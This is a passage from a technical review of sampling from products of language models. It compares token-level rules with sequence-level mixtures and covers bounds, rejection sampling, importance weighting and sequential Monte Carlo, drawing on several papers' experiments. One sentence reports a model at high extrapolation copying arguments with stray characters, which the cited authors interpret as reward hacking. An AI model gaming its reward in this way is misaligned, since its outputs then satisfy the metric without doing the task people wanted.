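If the coding model had matched the base model on school mathematics, the combination would have reproduced the mathematics model's answers and scored 50.2. It scored nine points lower, so the coding model departs from the base model there too. The mathematics model must also depart from the base model on programming problems, since it scores 13.4 on HumanEval+ against the base model's 3.7. The two models might still depart from the base model at different tokens within each solution, as the theorem requires. Measuring c(h) would show whether they do, but Kumar and colleagues don't report it.

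Kumar and colleagues also tried more than two specialists, and quality collapsed. The combination often wrote what looked like a complete program and then continued with gibberish. They suspect that the models' predictions of when to stop conflicted, which is plausible because specialists are likely to interfere with each other at the end marker.

Their third theorem extends the result to models that act on different abstract features, such as two aspects of style, even if both affect the same tokens. The proof relies on the token-level rule being equal to the product of whole-response probabilities, a step Kumar and colleagues call "a simple application of the chain rule". That step drops the local normalizers, which need not be 1 in this setting.

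Suppose every response has two tokens and either has or lacks each of two features, with all four combinations equally likely under the base model. Specialist 1 raises the probability of the first feature to 0.9 and leaves the second at 0.5, and specialist 2 does the reverse. Under the sequence-level product, each feature is then present with probability 0.9, independently of the other. Suppose also that the first token shows whether the features match (both present or both absent), and the second shows whether the first feature is present. Each specialist alone gives the two possible first tokens 0.5 each, so the token-level rule does too, but under the sequence-level product the probability of a match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. As a result, each feature is present 74% of the time under the token-level rule instead of 90%. The theorem therefore holds for the sequence-level product but not, in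 general, for the rule that Kumar and colleagues apply at each token.

### Finding the single most probable response

The theorem behind Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD) needs no normalizer, because dividing every score by the same Z does not change which response scores highest.

Shi and colleagues prove that the response y′ with the largest unnormalized product is the most probable under the reference model among responses whose blended reward is at least that of y′. The product for a response equals its reference probability times an increasing function of its blended reward. If another response met this reward threshold and had a higher reference probability, its product would be larger than that of y′, which is a contradiction. The threshold depends on y′, so a user can't choose a reward level in advance and use the theorem to find the best response at that level.

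Greedy search on the combined models can fail to find y′ even when it finds the most probable response of each model alone. Suppose two models both start with b 60% of the time and with a 40% of the time. After a, both give the next token a probability of 0.9 for a. After b, model 1 gives 0.9 to a and model 2 gives 0.9 to b. Greedy search finds the most probable response of each model, which is ba for model 1 and bb for model 2, both at 0.54. With equal weights, the product is 0.36 for aa but only 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for ba and bb. Greedy search on the combined models still starts with b, so it ends with a response whose score is half the maximum.

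The gap grows quickly with length. If the pattern after the first token continues for ten tokens, greedy search still finds the best response for each model separately, but on the combination it finds a response whose product is about 40,000 times smaller than the best one. A beam search that keeps two partial responses would find the best response in this example, but for any fixed number of beams, a vocabulary with enough openings like b can make the search fail.

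### Bounds on the divergence

Outside the exact cases, the question is how large KL(q ‖ p*) = log Z − E_q[S] can get. With non-negative weights that sum to one, Z is at most 1 and log Z is at most 0, so

KL(q ‖ p*) ≤ E_q[−S]

The right-hand side is the average total disagreement, Σ −log c(h), along responses sampled from q. Sampling from q already requires computing c(h) at each token, so estimating the bound takes almost no extra computation. But the bound includes all disagreement, even though only uneven disagreement makes q inexact.

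Hoeffding's lemma gives a bound that ignores the even part. The lemma states that for a random variable X between a and b, log E[exp(X)] − E[X] is at most (b − a)²/8. Taking S for X makes the left-hand side the divergence itself, so

KL(q ‖ p*) ≤ (max S − min S)²/8

The earlier examples show how the two compare, in nats:

| Example | KL(q ‖ p*) | E_q[−S] | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, disagreement after b only | 0.032 | 0.26 | 0.033 |
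| The same with ten tokens of disagreement | 1.87 | 2.55 | 3.26 |
| c = 0.9 at each of exactly 100 tokens | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| c = 0.99 at every token, 300 tokens on average, no length limit | 1.6 | 3.0 | infinite |

Hoeffding's bound is nearly tight in the first row because S takes two values that are close together with equal probability, which gives the largest variance possible for its range. The bound fails in the last row because a response can be arbitrarily long. If responses have at most T tokens and −log c(h) never exceeds d, then S lies between −Td and 0 and the divergence is at most T²d²/8. For d = 0.01, that limit is 0.005 nats at 20 tokens and 1.1 nats at 300. The bound therefore guarantees a small divergence for short answers from similar models but is weak for a page of text.

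In practice nobody knows the extremes of S over all responses, but one could estimate the divergence from samples of q by subtracting the average of S from the log of the average of exp(S). This estimate is too low on average, because the log of a sample average tends to underestimate the log of the true average. The bias would be worst where p* concentrates on responses that q rarely generates.

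With two models, the divergence also has a neat expression in terms of Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order w is D_w(P ‖ Q) = log(Σ P^w · Q^(1 − w))/(w − 1). If model 1 has weight w and model 2 has weight 1 − w, then

−log c(h) = (1 − w) · D_w(π_1(· | h) ‖ π_2(· | h))

and −log Z is the same expression for the distributions over whole responses. Hence KL(q ‖ p*) is 1 − w times the difference between two quantities: the next-token Rényi divergences, summed along samples from q, and the Rényi divergence between the whole-response distributions. If Rényi divergences added up over tokens in this way, the token-level product would be exact. KL divergences do have such a chain rule, provided one averages over samples from the first distribution, but Rényi divergences don't.

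### Bounding and correcting the Q-functions

The same problem arose earlier in robotics. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, averaged the soft Q-functions of two policies and proved an upper bound on how much the average overestimates the optimal Q-function for the averaged reward. The bound is built from the Rényi divergences of order 1/2 between the two policies in future states, and it equals the value of an adversary who picks future actions to make the policies disagree as much as possible.

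For text the argument takes one line. The continuation value satisfies V(h) ≥ c(h) · min_s V(hs), and applying this repeatedly gives

−log V(hs) ≤ the largest total of −log c over any continuation of hs

The left-hand side times β is the overestimate. Haarnoja and colleagues also bounded the loss from acting on the averaged Q-function, and called that bound "likely quite loose". The worst case is a poor guide for text. In the last row of the table, −log V is 1.4 at every prefix, but the worst continuation never ends, so the bound is infinite. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, it would be about 20.

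They drew a useful conclusion all the same: policies that stay highly random diverge less and should combine better. Aligned language models have a counterpart. Let R be the largest difference between the rewards of any two responses, for whichever objective has the widest range. If each model is the exact optimum for its reward, then log V(h) equals log E_ref[exp(Σ_i w_i r_i/β)] − Σ_i w_i log E_ref[exp(r_i/β)], with averages over completions of h from the reference model. Jensen's inequality bounds the first term from below and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the others from above, which gives

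−log V(h) ≤ R²/(8β²)

This holds at every prefix, however long the rest of the response. So log V(hs) varies by at most R²/(8β²) between tokens, and applying Hoeffding's lemma again shows that the token-level rule is within R⁴/(512β⁴) nats of the exact rule at each prefix. For R = β, that is 0.002 nats per token, or at most 0.6 nats over 300 tokens. For R = 10β, it is almost 20 nats per token, which is too loose to be useful. Liu and colleagues used a ratio of 10 in their simplest experiment, where the reward was 0 or −1 and β was 0.1. The token-level rule is therefore provably close to exact under strong regularization, but real training may well use a β too small for the proof to help.

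The correction term C of Hunt and colleagues, which is −β · log V(hs) for text, gives the overestimate exactly for any number of policies. They trained a neural network to predict C from the state, the action and the weight b of one policy. The training uses the recursion that C satisfies and the same recorded experience that trained the policies. It doesn't require the rewards, but it becomes harder with more than two policies.

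Their experiments compared the corrected and uncorrected combinations. The simplest took place on a grid of 8 × 8 squares, with three pairs of tasks at equal weights:

- When one task rewarded going left and the other going up, the uncorrected combination did well, since a single route could serve both.
- When one rewarded left and the other right, it failed to commit to either side.
- In a pair that Hunt and colleagues call "tricky", each task gave its full reward at its own spot in one corner. The opposite corner gave 0.75 on both tasks at once. At equal weights the compromise is worth 0.75 and either spot only 0.5, but the uncorrected combination went to the wrong corner.

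The corrected policy was optimal for all three pairs. The tricky pair is the closest analogue of the two-token example. Its two policies move in the same direction until they reach the corner, where they diverge.

Hunt and colleagues then built tasks on which they expected the uncorrected policy to fail, using a simulated point mass, a robot arm with five joints, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". The corrected policy mostly found the compromise, and the uncorrected one did not. In an ant task with two incompatible targets, the uncorrected policy tended to stop somewhere between them. Because the tasks were selected this way, the results show that the missing term can matter a great deal, but not how often it does. The experiments used learned, imperfect policies, so the effect also occurs outside the theory.

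To reduce computation, they also tried learning C only at equal weights and multiplying it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. This did almost as well except on the point mass. The factor is also a decent approximation in the two-token example. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, −log V(b) is 0.37, and the shortcut gives 0.38.

Another baseline in these experiments always follows whichever existing policy has the highest value on the new task. Hunt and colleagues proved that it never does worse than any of the policies it draws on. The uncorrected combination has no such guarantee and can do worse. For example, suppose one language model starts with token a 99% of the time and a second does so 50% of the time, and both otherwise start with token b. The models agree after a, but after b they assign probabilities 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9, respectively, to two options at each of the next ten tokens. At equal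 weights, the regularized blended reward of q falls short of the optimum by 0.37β. Model 1 alone falls short by only 0.06β, because it starts with b just 1% of the time, while q does so 9% of the time.

### Negative weights

Several inequalities reverse when the reference model has a negative weight, as it does in decoding-time realignment (DeRa) at λ > 1. In that case log c(h) = (λ − 1) · D_λ(π(· | h) ‖ π_ref(· | h)) ≥ 0, so S ≥ 0, V ≥ 1, and the weighted sum of Q-functions underestimates the optimum. The bound by E_q[−S] no longer holds, but KL(q ‖ p*) ≤ log Z does because S ≥ 0. For an exact optimum, log Z ≤ (λ − 1)R/β. Hoeffding's bound still holds.

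The error also changes direction. Suppose the reference model gives all four two-token responses equal probability, and the aligned model differs from it only after b, where it gives 0.9 to a and 0.1 to b. The response ba has the highest reward. As λ grows, the penalty weakens and the optimum should move towards ba. The exact mixture starts with b 62% of the time at λ = 2, 90% at λ = 5 and 99% at λ = 10. The token-level product starts with b 50% of the time at every λ, because amplifying the preference for a over b after b doesn't change the probability of the first token. In this example, q undersamples prefixes on which the models disagree, whereas with positive weights it oversamples them.

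Extrapolation also multiplies any training error in the aligned model's log-probability by λ. This affects p* and q alike, so odd text at large λ is not by itself evidence that the shortcut failed. Liu and colleagues found such text at λ = 10, where an answer about fake credit cards ran words together. At λ = 5, the model was supposed to rewrite arguments in natural prose but copied them and inserted stray characters, which they interpret as reward hacking.

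Shi and colleagues also tested weights outside the usual range, from 1 to 5 for a model tuned for helpfulness and from 0 to −4 for one tuned for safety. Harmlessness scores fell steadily from −8.3 to −14.9, as intended, and the printed responses remained readable, whereas averaging the models' parameters produced a single repeated word. Because decoding was greedy, these results show that the combined logits still rank sensible tokens first, but they give no evidence about the distribution.

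With three or more models and mixed signs, c(h) can fall on either side of 1. In the counterexample to Kumar and colleagues' feature theorem, c(h) is 1.64 after one first token and 0.36 after the other, while Z is exactly 1. Checking only whether Z is 1 would therefore miss the error.

### The arithmetic mixture

The arithmetic mixture Σ_i w_i π_i(y) needs no normalization because it already sums to one over responses. To sample from it, a program picks one model, choosing model i with probability w_i, and generates the whole response with that model.

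Sampling the sequence-level mixture means picking one model at random and using it for the whole response. Averaging next-token probabilities with fixed weights is equivalent to picking a new model at every token. If one model always writes aa and the other always writes bb, averaging with equal weights produces ab or ba half the time, which neither model would write. The correct next-token form multiplies each weight by the probability that its model gave to the prefix, so the weights shift towards the model that better predicts the text so far.

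But exact sampling does not help if the distribution is wrong. The arithmetic mixture gives high probability to responses that any one model rates highly, while p* favors responses to which every model gives reasonable probability. If a helpful and a harmless model are mixed arithmetically at equal weights, half of the responses come from a model that never learned to avoid harm. In the ten-token example, the arithmetic mixture falls short of the optimum by 3.4β and the token-level product by only 1.87β, so approximating p* works better there than sampling exactly from the arithmetic mixture.

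The arithmetic mixture can still be used to sample exactly from p*. With non-negative weights that sum to one, the weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities for a response never exceeds the arithmetic mean. A program can therefore draw a response from the arithmetic mixture, keep it with probability equal to the ratio of the geometric to the arithmetic mean, and otherwise try again. It can also draw from q and keep the response with probability exp(S(y)). Either way, each attempt succeeds with probability Z, so an exact sample takes 1/Z attempts on average. That is two attempts in the ten-token example, but about 38,000 when c is 0.9 at each of exactly 100 tokens, even though q already equals p* in that case. For exact optima, the bound on −log V implies that the average number of attempts is at most exp(R²/(8β²)), which is 1.13 for R = β and about 270,000 for R = 10β.

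## Experiments that correct the product of several models

Rejection sampling corrects the token-level product q exactly. It draws a response y from q, keeps it with probability exp(S(y)), and otherwise tries again. The kept responses follow the sequence-level mixture p*, because q(y) · exp(S(y)) is the unnormalized product F(y). The acceptance rate is Z, which is 0.8 in the two-token example.

Because exp(S(y)) is a product of local normalizers, the program can reject a response before finishing it. After drawing a token at prefix h, it continues with probability c(h) and otherwise discards the partial response and starts again. Redrawing only the latest token would reproduce q. Restarting from the beginning lets a disagreement late in a response lower the probability of the tokens that led to it.

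Rejection sampling, however, scales badly with response length. If a response consists of fifty independent copies of the two-token example, the acceptance rate is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000, even though q is only 1.6 nats from p*. Experimenters therefore use corrections that need less computation but are exact only in the limit of many samples.

### Importance weights

Importance weighting keeps every sample as a candidate. The program draws M responses from q, gives each the weight exp(S(y)), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. With M = 1 the weight has no effect. With M = 2 in the two-token example, the program returns a response starting with "a" 56% of the time, compared with 50% for q and 62.5% for exact sampling from the target distribution.

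Unlike rejection, importance weighting loses no samples to disagreement between the models that is the same along every response. If every response has exactly 100 tokens and c is 0.9 at each one, the weights are all equal and every sample counts in full.

The usual measure of how much the weights differ is the effective sample size,

(Σ_m w_m)² / Σ_m w_m²

where w_m is the weight of sample m. It equals M when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single sample has nearly all the weight. For the fifty copies, 1,000 samples from q have an effective sample size of about 48. That is wasteful, but rejection would keep on average 0.014 of those 1,000.

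### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance weighting spends as much computation on a bad beginning as on a good one, because it compares responses only when they are complete. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) compares them while they grow. In the form that Chan and colleagues use, applied to the product of models, it works as follows:

1. Start M empty responses, called particles, each with weight 1.
2. Extend every unfinished particle by one token drawn from q(s | h), and multiply its weight by c(h).
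3. Compute the effective sample size of the particles.
4. If it is below a chosen fraction of M, draw M new particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Give each new particle the average of the old weights.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every particle has ended. Then pick one particle in proportion to its weight.

In the longer version of the two-token example, the models agree after a first token a and disagree for ten tokens after b. Suppose five of ten particles start with each. After one token of disagreement, the weights are 1 and 0.6 and the effective sample size is 9.4. After two, they are 1 and 0.36 and the effective sample size is 8.2. Chan and colleagues resample when the effective sample size falls below 90% of M, so the program would resample here, and on average 7.4 of the ten new particles would start with a. The remaining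 tokens of disagreement would shift the balance further toward a.

Resampling helps most in long responses. The average of the final weights is an unbiased estimate of Z, so its accuracy is a fair way to compare the methods. For the fifty copies with ten particles, the mean squared relative error of that estimate is 1.97 with importance weighting and 0.37 when the program resamples after every copy. However, resampling reduces diversity because resampled particles share their beginnings, so all ten final particles may have the same opening.

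The procedure also applies the length penalty that q leaves out. A particle's weight stays fixed once its response ends, while each new token multiplies an unfinished particle's weight by c(h), which lowers it. Resampling therefore tends to replace long unfinished responses with copies of short finished ones.

But SMC in this form can favor a good opening only if some particle has already sampled it. The weights of unfinished particles reflect only the disagreement so far, which amounts to setting the continuation value V to 1. In a harder version of the example, both models start with a 0.1% of the time and with b otherwise. They agree after a, but after b they give 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 at each of twenty tokens. The exact mixture then starts with a 96% of the time. With ten particles, only about one run in a hundred includes a particle that starts with a, and resampling cannot help the other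 runs because all their particles start with b. An even chance of including such a particle takes almost 700 particles.

The remedy is to estimate V, which *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) does with learned "twist functions". These estimate the expected future value of a reward or potential from a partial response. The paper addresses the more general problem of sampling from the product of a model's distribution over text and a potential that scores complete sequences. Zhao and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, automated red-teaming (searching for prompts or outputs that expose a model's faults) and infilling are all cases of this problem. They train the twist functions contrastively, which generally means teaching a function to tell two sets of samples apart.

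For the product of several models, the ideal twist function is V. If the program draws each token in proportion to f(s | h) · V(hs), which is the exact next-token rule, every particle keeps the same weight Z and one particle is enough. Even a poor estimate of V can help a great deal. In the harder example, V(b) is about 0.00004. If a learned function overestimated it by a factor of ten, the program would still start with token a 73% of the time, compared with 0.1% under q. Hunt and colleagues' learned correction for robot policies, β times the negative logarithm of V, serves the same purpose.

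### The estimate of Z as a measure of the bias

SMC produces a by-product that measures how far q is from p*. Call the average final weight Ẑ. With one particle, Ẑ is exp(S(y)) for a response drawn from q, so the average of its logarithm is E_q[S]. By the bias identity,

E[log Ẑ] = log Z − KL(q ‖ p*) for M = 1

As M grows, E[log Ẑ] rises to log Z, and the total rise is the divergence of the token-level product from the mixture, in nats. Multiplying this divergence by β gives how much lower the regularized reward of q is than that of the mixture.

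With importance weighting, the average log of the mean weight never falls as M increases. This is because the mean of M weights equals the average of the M means that leave one weight out, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Between the two ends of the curve, the remaining distance to log Z is an upper bound on the bias of the corrected sampler. Chan and colleagues take this bound from earlier work, including that of Zhao and colleagues. With two particles in the two-token example, the remaining distance is 0.016 nats, and the divergence of the corrected samples from p* is 0.008 nats.

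The table shows E[log Ẑ] under plain importance weighting for the three examples. The last column gives the true log Z.

| Example | 1 particle | 10 particles | log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, disagreement after b only | −0.255 | −0.226 | −0.223 |
| The same with ten tokens of disagreement | −2.55 | −0.75 | −0.69 |
| Opening a at 0.1%, twenty tokens of disagreement after b | −10.21 | −10.14 | −6.87 |

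The curve in the last row is nearly flat. Going from ten to 25 particles adds only another 0.09 nats, yet q is 3.3 nats from p*. A plateau is good evidence that the sampler has converged only if q sometimes samples the responses to which p* gives high probability.

An upper bound on log Z would expose the error. The average of S over exact samples from p* is log Z + KL(p* ‖ q), which is at least log Z. In the last row this average is −0.36, far above −10.14, and a gap that wide would be a reason not to trust the plateau. Zhao and colleagues use both upper and lower bounds on log Z to evaluate samplers. Exact samples are hard to get, but rejection sampling can produce them when Z is not too small.

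### Two prompts, one model

Chan and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment with the physicists and the authors only scored a fixed set of completions, so it didn't show whether sampling with a correction produces better text. To find out, they used tasks with checkable answers: writing a JSON object that fits a given schema, sorting a list of words alphabetically, and writing an SQL database query that returns the right result.

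The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion) on 100 problems per task. In the main setting, the two components were the same model with different prompts. For word sorting, one prompt explained alphabetical order at length and the other showed a worked example. Each component had weight one half, the sampling temperature was 1, and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) used ten particles. The score was the share of the combined distribution that fell on correct answers, estimated by the total weight of the correct particles and averaged over five random seeds.

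Chan and colleagues tried four ways of combining the two string probabilities: the minimum, the geometric mean (the product of the earlier sections), the arithmetic mean and the maximum. Their preprint of March 2026 reports, for each task and model, the best result among these combinations under the token-level rule and under SMC. The table gives seven of the nine cases, as percentages with 95% confidence intervals:

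| Task | Model | Better prompt alone | Token-level rule | SMC, 10 particles | SMC, 25 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | Qwen | 95.6 | 96.4 ± 0.7 | 96.0 ± 0.2 | 95.8 ± 0.3 |
| JSON | Phi-4 | 83.5 | 87.2 ± 4.4 | 87.4 ± 0.3 | 87.8 ± 0.8 |
| JSON | Llama | 86.3 | 88.6 ± 4.4 | 88.9 ± 1.1 | 89.1 ± 0.4 |
| Word sorting | Qwen | 13.9 | 15.0 ± 2.3 | 15.3 ± 2.0 | 14.9 ± 1.3 |
| Word sorting | Phi-4 | 27.7 | 27.2 ± 5.1 | 28.2 ± 1.1 | 28.6 ± 1.0 |
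| Word sorting | Llama | 38.6 | 45.0 ± 2.9 | 42.3 ± 0.9 | 42.7 ± 0.6 |
| SQL | Qwen | 53.6 | 52.6 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 1.8 | 51.2 ± 0.9 |

The correction makes little difference here. With ten particles, SMC does better than the token-level rule in four rows and worse in three, and the intervals overlap in every row. The largest gap is on word sorting with Llama, where the token-level rule does better. Combining the prompts matters more than correcting the combination, at least for JSON with Phi-4 and Llama, where both methods score two to four points above the better prompt.

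This comparison is probably slightly biased against SMC. The token-level rule corresponds to a single particle, so its scores are noisier, and the best of four noisy scores tends to be too high by chance. Ten weighted particles give a steadier estimate, as the narrower intervals show. But if the correction had improved scores by several points, the difference would still have been visible.

A revised version of the paper adds two tasks and changes the prompts for SQL, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with those above. Its results are more favourable to the correction. On word sorting with Phi-4 and the geometric mean, accuracy is higher under SMC (28.5%) than under the token-level rule (26.2%), as expected, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty the March version gave for Phi-4's token-level score. Chan and colleagues conclude that approximating the string-level distribution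 more closely helped on every task except MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

The MMLU result is weaker evidence against the correction than it seems, because it compares the combined distribution with the better single prompt, not SMC with the token-level rule. The two prompts are also almost the same. Both contain five worked examples, and they differ in capitalization, line breaks and the wording of a separator, so there is little to gain from combining them and little disagreement to correct. The answers are also short, and the earlier bounds are tightest for short answers.

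### Does a better approximation give better answers?

Chan and colleagues also looked for a link between approximation quality and accuracy without relying on the token-level baseline. For each problem, they ran SMC with different numbers of particles and recorded log Ẑ and the expected accuracy. Across these runs, the two had a moderate positive correlation for the minimum and the geometric mean, but often a weak negative correlation for the arithmetic mean and the maximum.

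The positive correlation is the paper's most direct evidence that correcting the geometric mean improves its answers, but the size of the correlation is hard to translate into anything practical. Before pooling the results, Chan and colleagues rescaled both quantities for each problem to have the same mean and spread. This makes easy and hard problems comparable but removes the units, so the correlation would be the same whether the correction raised accuracy by 0.2 points or by 20.

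The arithmetic mixture gives each response the average of its probabilities under the two prompts, so its expected accuracy is exactly the average of the two prompts' accuracies. The SMC results are within one percentage point of this average in all nine combinations of task and model. With Phi-4 on JSON, for example, the average is 81.5% and SMC gives 81.3%. Chan and colleagues treat this agreement as a check on their implementation. It is a good check, but it doesn't test how well SMC removes bias. For the arithmetic mixture, the average of the prefix probabilities is already the correct next-token rule, so c(h) is 1 at every prefix and there is no bias to remove. By the same argument, log Ẑ should be constant, and any correlation with accuracy is likely to be numerical noise.

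Exact sampling from the arithmetic mixture can't be more accurate than the better of two prompts, because its accuracy is the average of theirs. The geometric mean can exceed the better prompt's accuracy, and it did in six of the nine cases in the SMC experiments of March 2026. The gains came mostly from problems that both prompts solved some of the time. Combining the prompts helped little if one already solved a problem reliably, and it didn't help if both failed. Qwen's problems tended to fall into these two groups, which Chan and colleagues suggest may be why it gained less than Llama.

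The revised paper adds prompts one at a time, using the minimum and ten particles. Going from one prompt to two helped in most settings. Beyond two, accuracy kept rising for Llama and Phi-4 but fell for Qwen on word sorting and SQL. More prompts have more places to disagree, so ten particles may also approximate the target less well. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of changing the target.

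### Where the correction comes from, and what it costs

In the particle study, E[log Ẑ] stopped rising noticeably at around 10 to 25 particles for all three original tasks. Taken at face value, this means that the bias of q on these tasks is small enough for a few particles to remove. Chan and colleagues plot the curves without tabulating them in nats, so a reader can't recover KL(q ‖ p*) for each task. The harder example above is also a reason for caution, because a curve can flatten at the wrong height when the best openings are rare. (Whether samplers of this kind reach their targets is a live dispute for single-model sharpening as well.)

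In an ablation in the revised paper, Chan and colleagues used the minimum as the combination and varied the threshold at which SMC resamples, from never resampling to a threshold of 90% of M. For every task and model, the average accuracies at different thresholds were within 0.8 points of each other. Without resampling, SMC is plain importance weighting, so they attribute the improvement over the token-level rule mainly to the weights.

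The same numbers also suggest that the weights were fairly even. On JSON and word sorting, accuracy at thresholds of 30% and 60% is within 0.1 points of accuracy without resampling, and often identical to the last printed digit, including the confidence interval. Frequent resampling would have changed the random draws and therefore the results, so the effective sample size seems to have stayed above six of ten particles most of the time. If S were normally distributed, that would put the uncorrected sampler no more than about a quarter of a nat from its target. This inference is rough and applies to the minimum, not the geometric mean, and ten particles can't reveal rare responses with very large weights. Still, it is consistent with the small differences in accuracy, since correcting samples with such even weights can't change much.

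Even a small correction is expensive. On the JSON task, the average time per problem in seconds was:

| Model | One prompt | Token-level rule | SMC, 10 particles | SMC, 25 particles | SMC, 75 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.76 | 2.34 | 15.24 | 32.88 | 104.30 |
| Phi-4 | 1.42 | 3.84 | 23.27 | 59.90 | 167.59 |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 2.96 | 18.89 | 45.64 | 124.50 |

Sampling with ten particles takes six to seven times as long as the token-level rule, and 16 to 24 times as long as a single prompt. A user who can check answers automatically, as with JSON schemas, could instead use that time to draw several token-level responses and keep one that passes.

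### Different models and different vocabularies

Chan and colleagues also combined different models under the same prompt, which is closer to the case of aligned models. Llama, Qwen and Phi-4 split text into different tokens, so their next-token probabilities can't be multiplied directly. They therefore converted each model into one that predicts the next byte, by summing over all the tokens compatible with the text so far, and ran SMC byte by byte. This needs many more steps and takes 47 to 167 seconds per JSON problem with ten particles.

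The conversion also matters in theory because the local rule depends on how text is split into steps. If the vocabulary in the two-token example contained aa, ab, ba and bb as single tokens, one step would complete the response and q would equal p*. Splitting text into smaller pieces adds local normalizers and can add bias. The string-level mixture is defined on the text itself, so it doesn't depend on the split, but it differs from a mixture over token sequences when several token sequences spell the same text.

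Phi-4 and Llama together reached 41.1% on word sorting, against 38.6% for Llama alone with its better prompt. Qwen and Llama together reached 55.5% on SQL, against 53.6% for Qwen alone. On JSON, the best pair scored 92.6%, three points below Qwen alone. The gains on word sorting and SQL show that models from different developers can complement one another. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the correction, because they are between corrected combinations and single models.

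### Code written from several lines of reasoning

A diagnostic in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* gives the clearest case of a correction that changed the weights a lot but barely changed the answers. The method multiplies one model's answer predictions under several lines of reasoning, so its components differ only in context, as in Chan and colleagues' main setting. But each exponent is 1, so the exponents sum to four when there are four lines of reasoning.

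The diagnostic used Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming-contest problems, to compare the token-level rule with SMC using eight particles. SMC resampled whenever the effective sample size fell below four. This happened 2.74 times per problem on average, so the weights were often very uneven. Both methods produced usable Python code for 62 problems. The code was identical for 41 of them, and for 15 it differed only in variable names or in imports that didn't affect the program's structure. A manual review found the same logic in the other six. The paper concludes that the token-level rule, which needs less computation, is good enough for its main method.

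The exponents may explain why the weights could vary so much with so little effect. When the exponents sum to one, c(h) falls below 1 only where the components disagree, but when they sum to four, it falls below 1 wherever the model is uncertain, even if all four lines of reasoning lead to the same prediction. If each line gives two variable names a probability of 0.5 apiece, the products sum to 2 × 0.5^4 = 0.125, and an arbitrary choice of name cuts the particle's weight by a factor of eight. The string-level product therefore penalizes programs that contain many such choices. The correction applies that penalty, even though the number of such choices has no bearing on whether a program solves the problem.

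The design also leaves little for the correction to change. The model does most of its problem-solving in the reasoning, which both versions sample in the ordinary way, and SMC corrects only the final code. Large exponents then concentrate the probability on a few ways of writing that code, which is consistent with two thirds of the outputs being identical. The comparison also relies on reading the code rather than on test scores. The result is convincing enough for the case it covers, in which the components have largely agreed on the solution before the multiplication starts.

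### Products with constraints

Correction has had its most striking success with a different kind of product, that of a language model and a rule. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) aim to sample from a model's distribution over text, conditioned on the text satisfying a constraint. Exact sampling is generally intractable, so they approximate it with SMC. In their experiments, small open models outperformed models more than eight times their size, as well as fine-tuned commercial ones. They attribute the improvement to a better approximation of the conditional distribution.

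The coin-flip strings with exactly one 1 are a small example of this problem. Masking invalid tokens makes 100 twice as likely as each of the other two strings, and weighting each string by exp(S) makes all three equally likely. Part of the gain over larger models presumably comes from having the constraint, since a larger model without a checker may break the rule. Loula and colleagues' claim about the approximation is the part relevant to token-level products in general.

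Constraints produce much larger swings in S than two similar models do. If a grammar forces a token to which the model gives 1% probability, log c(h) is −4.6 at that step. Two models with c = 0.99 at every token would need about 460 tokens to reach the same total. A constraint can also have openings that no valid text completes, where V is zero, whereas two softmax models give every token some probability. SMC can therefore help a lot with constraints and only a little with a pair of prompts, and neither result predicts the benefit for another pair unless we know how S varies.

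### Models tuned for separate rewards

None of these experiments combined models tuned for separate rewards. Chan and colleagues combined either one model under two prompts or general-purpose instruction-tuned models. The marginal-sharpening diagnostic multiplied one model's predictions after different lines of reasoning, and Loula and colleagues multiplied a model by constraints. The components therefore disagreed for different reasons than in multi-objective decoding, where, for example, a model tuned for helpfulness starts to answer a dangerous question while a model tuned for harmlessness starts to refuse.

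The bias should be smaller for such models than for two prompts with different instructions. The KL penalty keeps each model close to the same reference model, so their predictions should nearly coincide on most tokens, whereas nothing comparable keeps the predictions under two different prompts close. For exact optima, −log V is at most R²/(8β²), so the bias is small when β is large relative to the range of the rewards.

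However, the tasks above, unlike conversation, have short, rigid answers. Chan and colleagues chose structured tasks long enough for differences between the two rules to appear, but they list the lack of tests on open-ended writing and dialogue among the paper's limitations. Response length varies far more in dialogue, and even mild disagreement at every token can make the exact mixture's responses much shorter than those of q. Checking whether an SQL query runs would not reveal this difference in length.

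Accuracy is also an indirect measure for aligned models. In terms of their training objective, the loss from sampling q instead of p* is β · KL(q ‖ p*), which the rise in E[log Ẑ] estimates directly, without a checkable answer. A few hundred values of S per prompt would give a first estimate, and token-level sampling produces them with almost no extra computation. Running SMC with learned twist functions could help find responses that are likely under p* but almost never sampled from q.

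## Experiments on a single model: temperature against sequence-level sharpening

Most experiments that compare a token-level product with its sequence-level target use only one model. Raising a model's probabilities to a whole-number power α is the same as multiplying α copies of it, each with weight 1. At the next token this gives

q(s | h) = p(s | h)^α / c(h), where c(h) = Σ_s p(s | h)^α

This is low-temperature sampling, a common way to make a model's output less random. The temperature is 1/α, so α = 4, the usual choice in this research, means a temperature of 0.25. The sequence-level counterpart is the power distribution,

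p*(y) = p(y)^α / Z

Because the weights now sum to α, c(h) falls below 1 wherever the model is uncertain, as it did with the code written from several lines of reasoning, even though identical copies never disagree. The quantity −log c(h) is α − 1 times the model's Rényi entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its next-token probabilities. S(y) therefore adds up uncertainty along a response, and low-temperature sampling is exact only if this total is the same for every response. No softmax model meets this condition, because the end marker causes the same problem as it does for products of different models.

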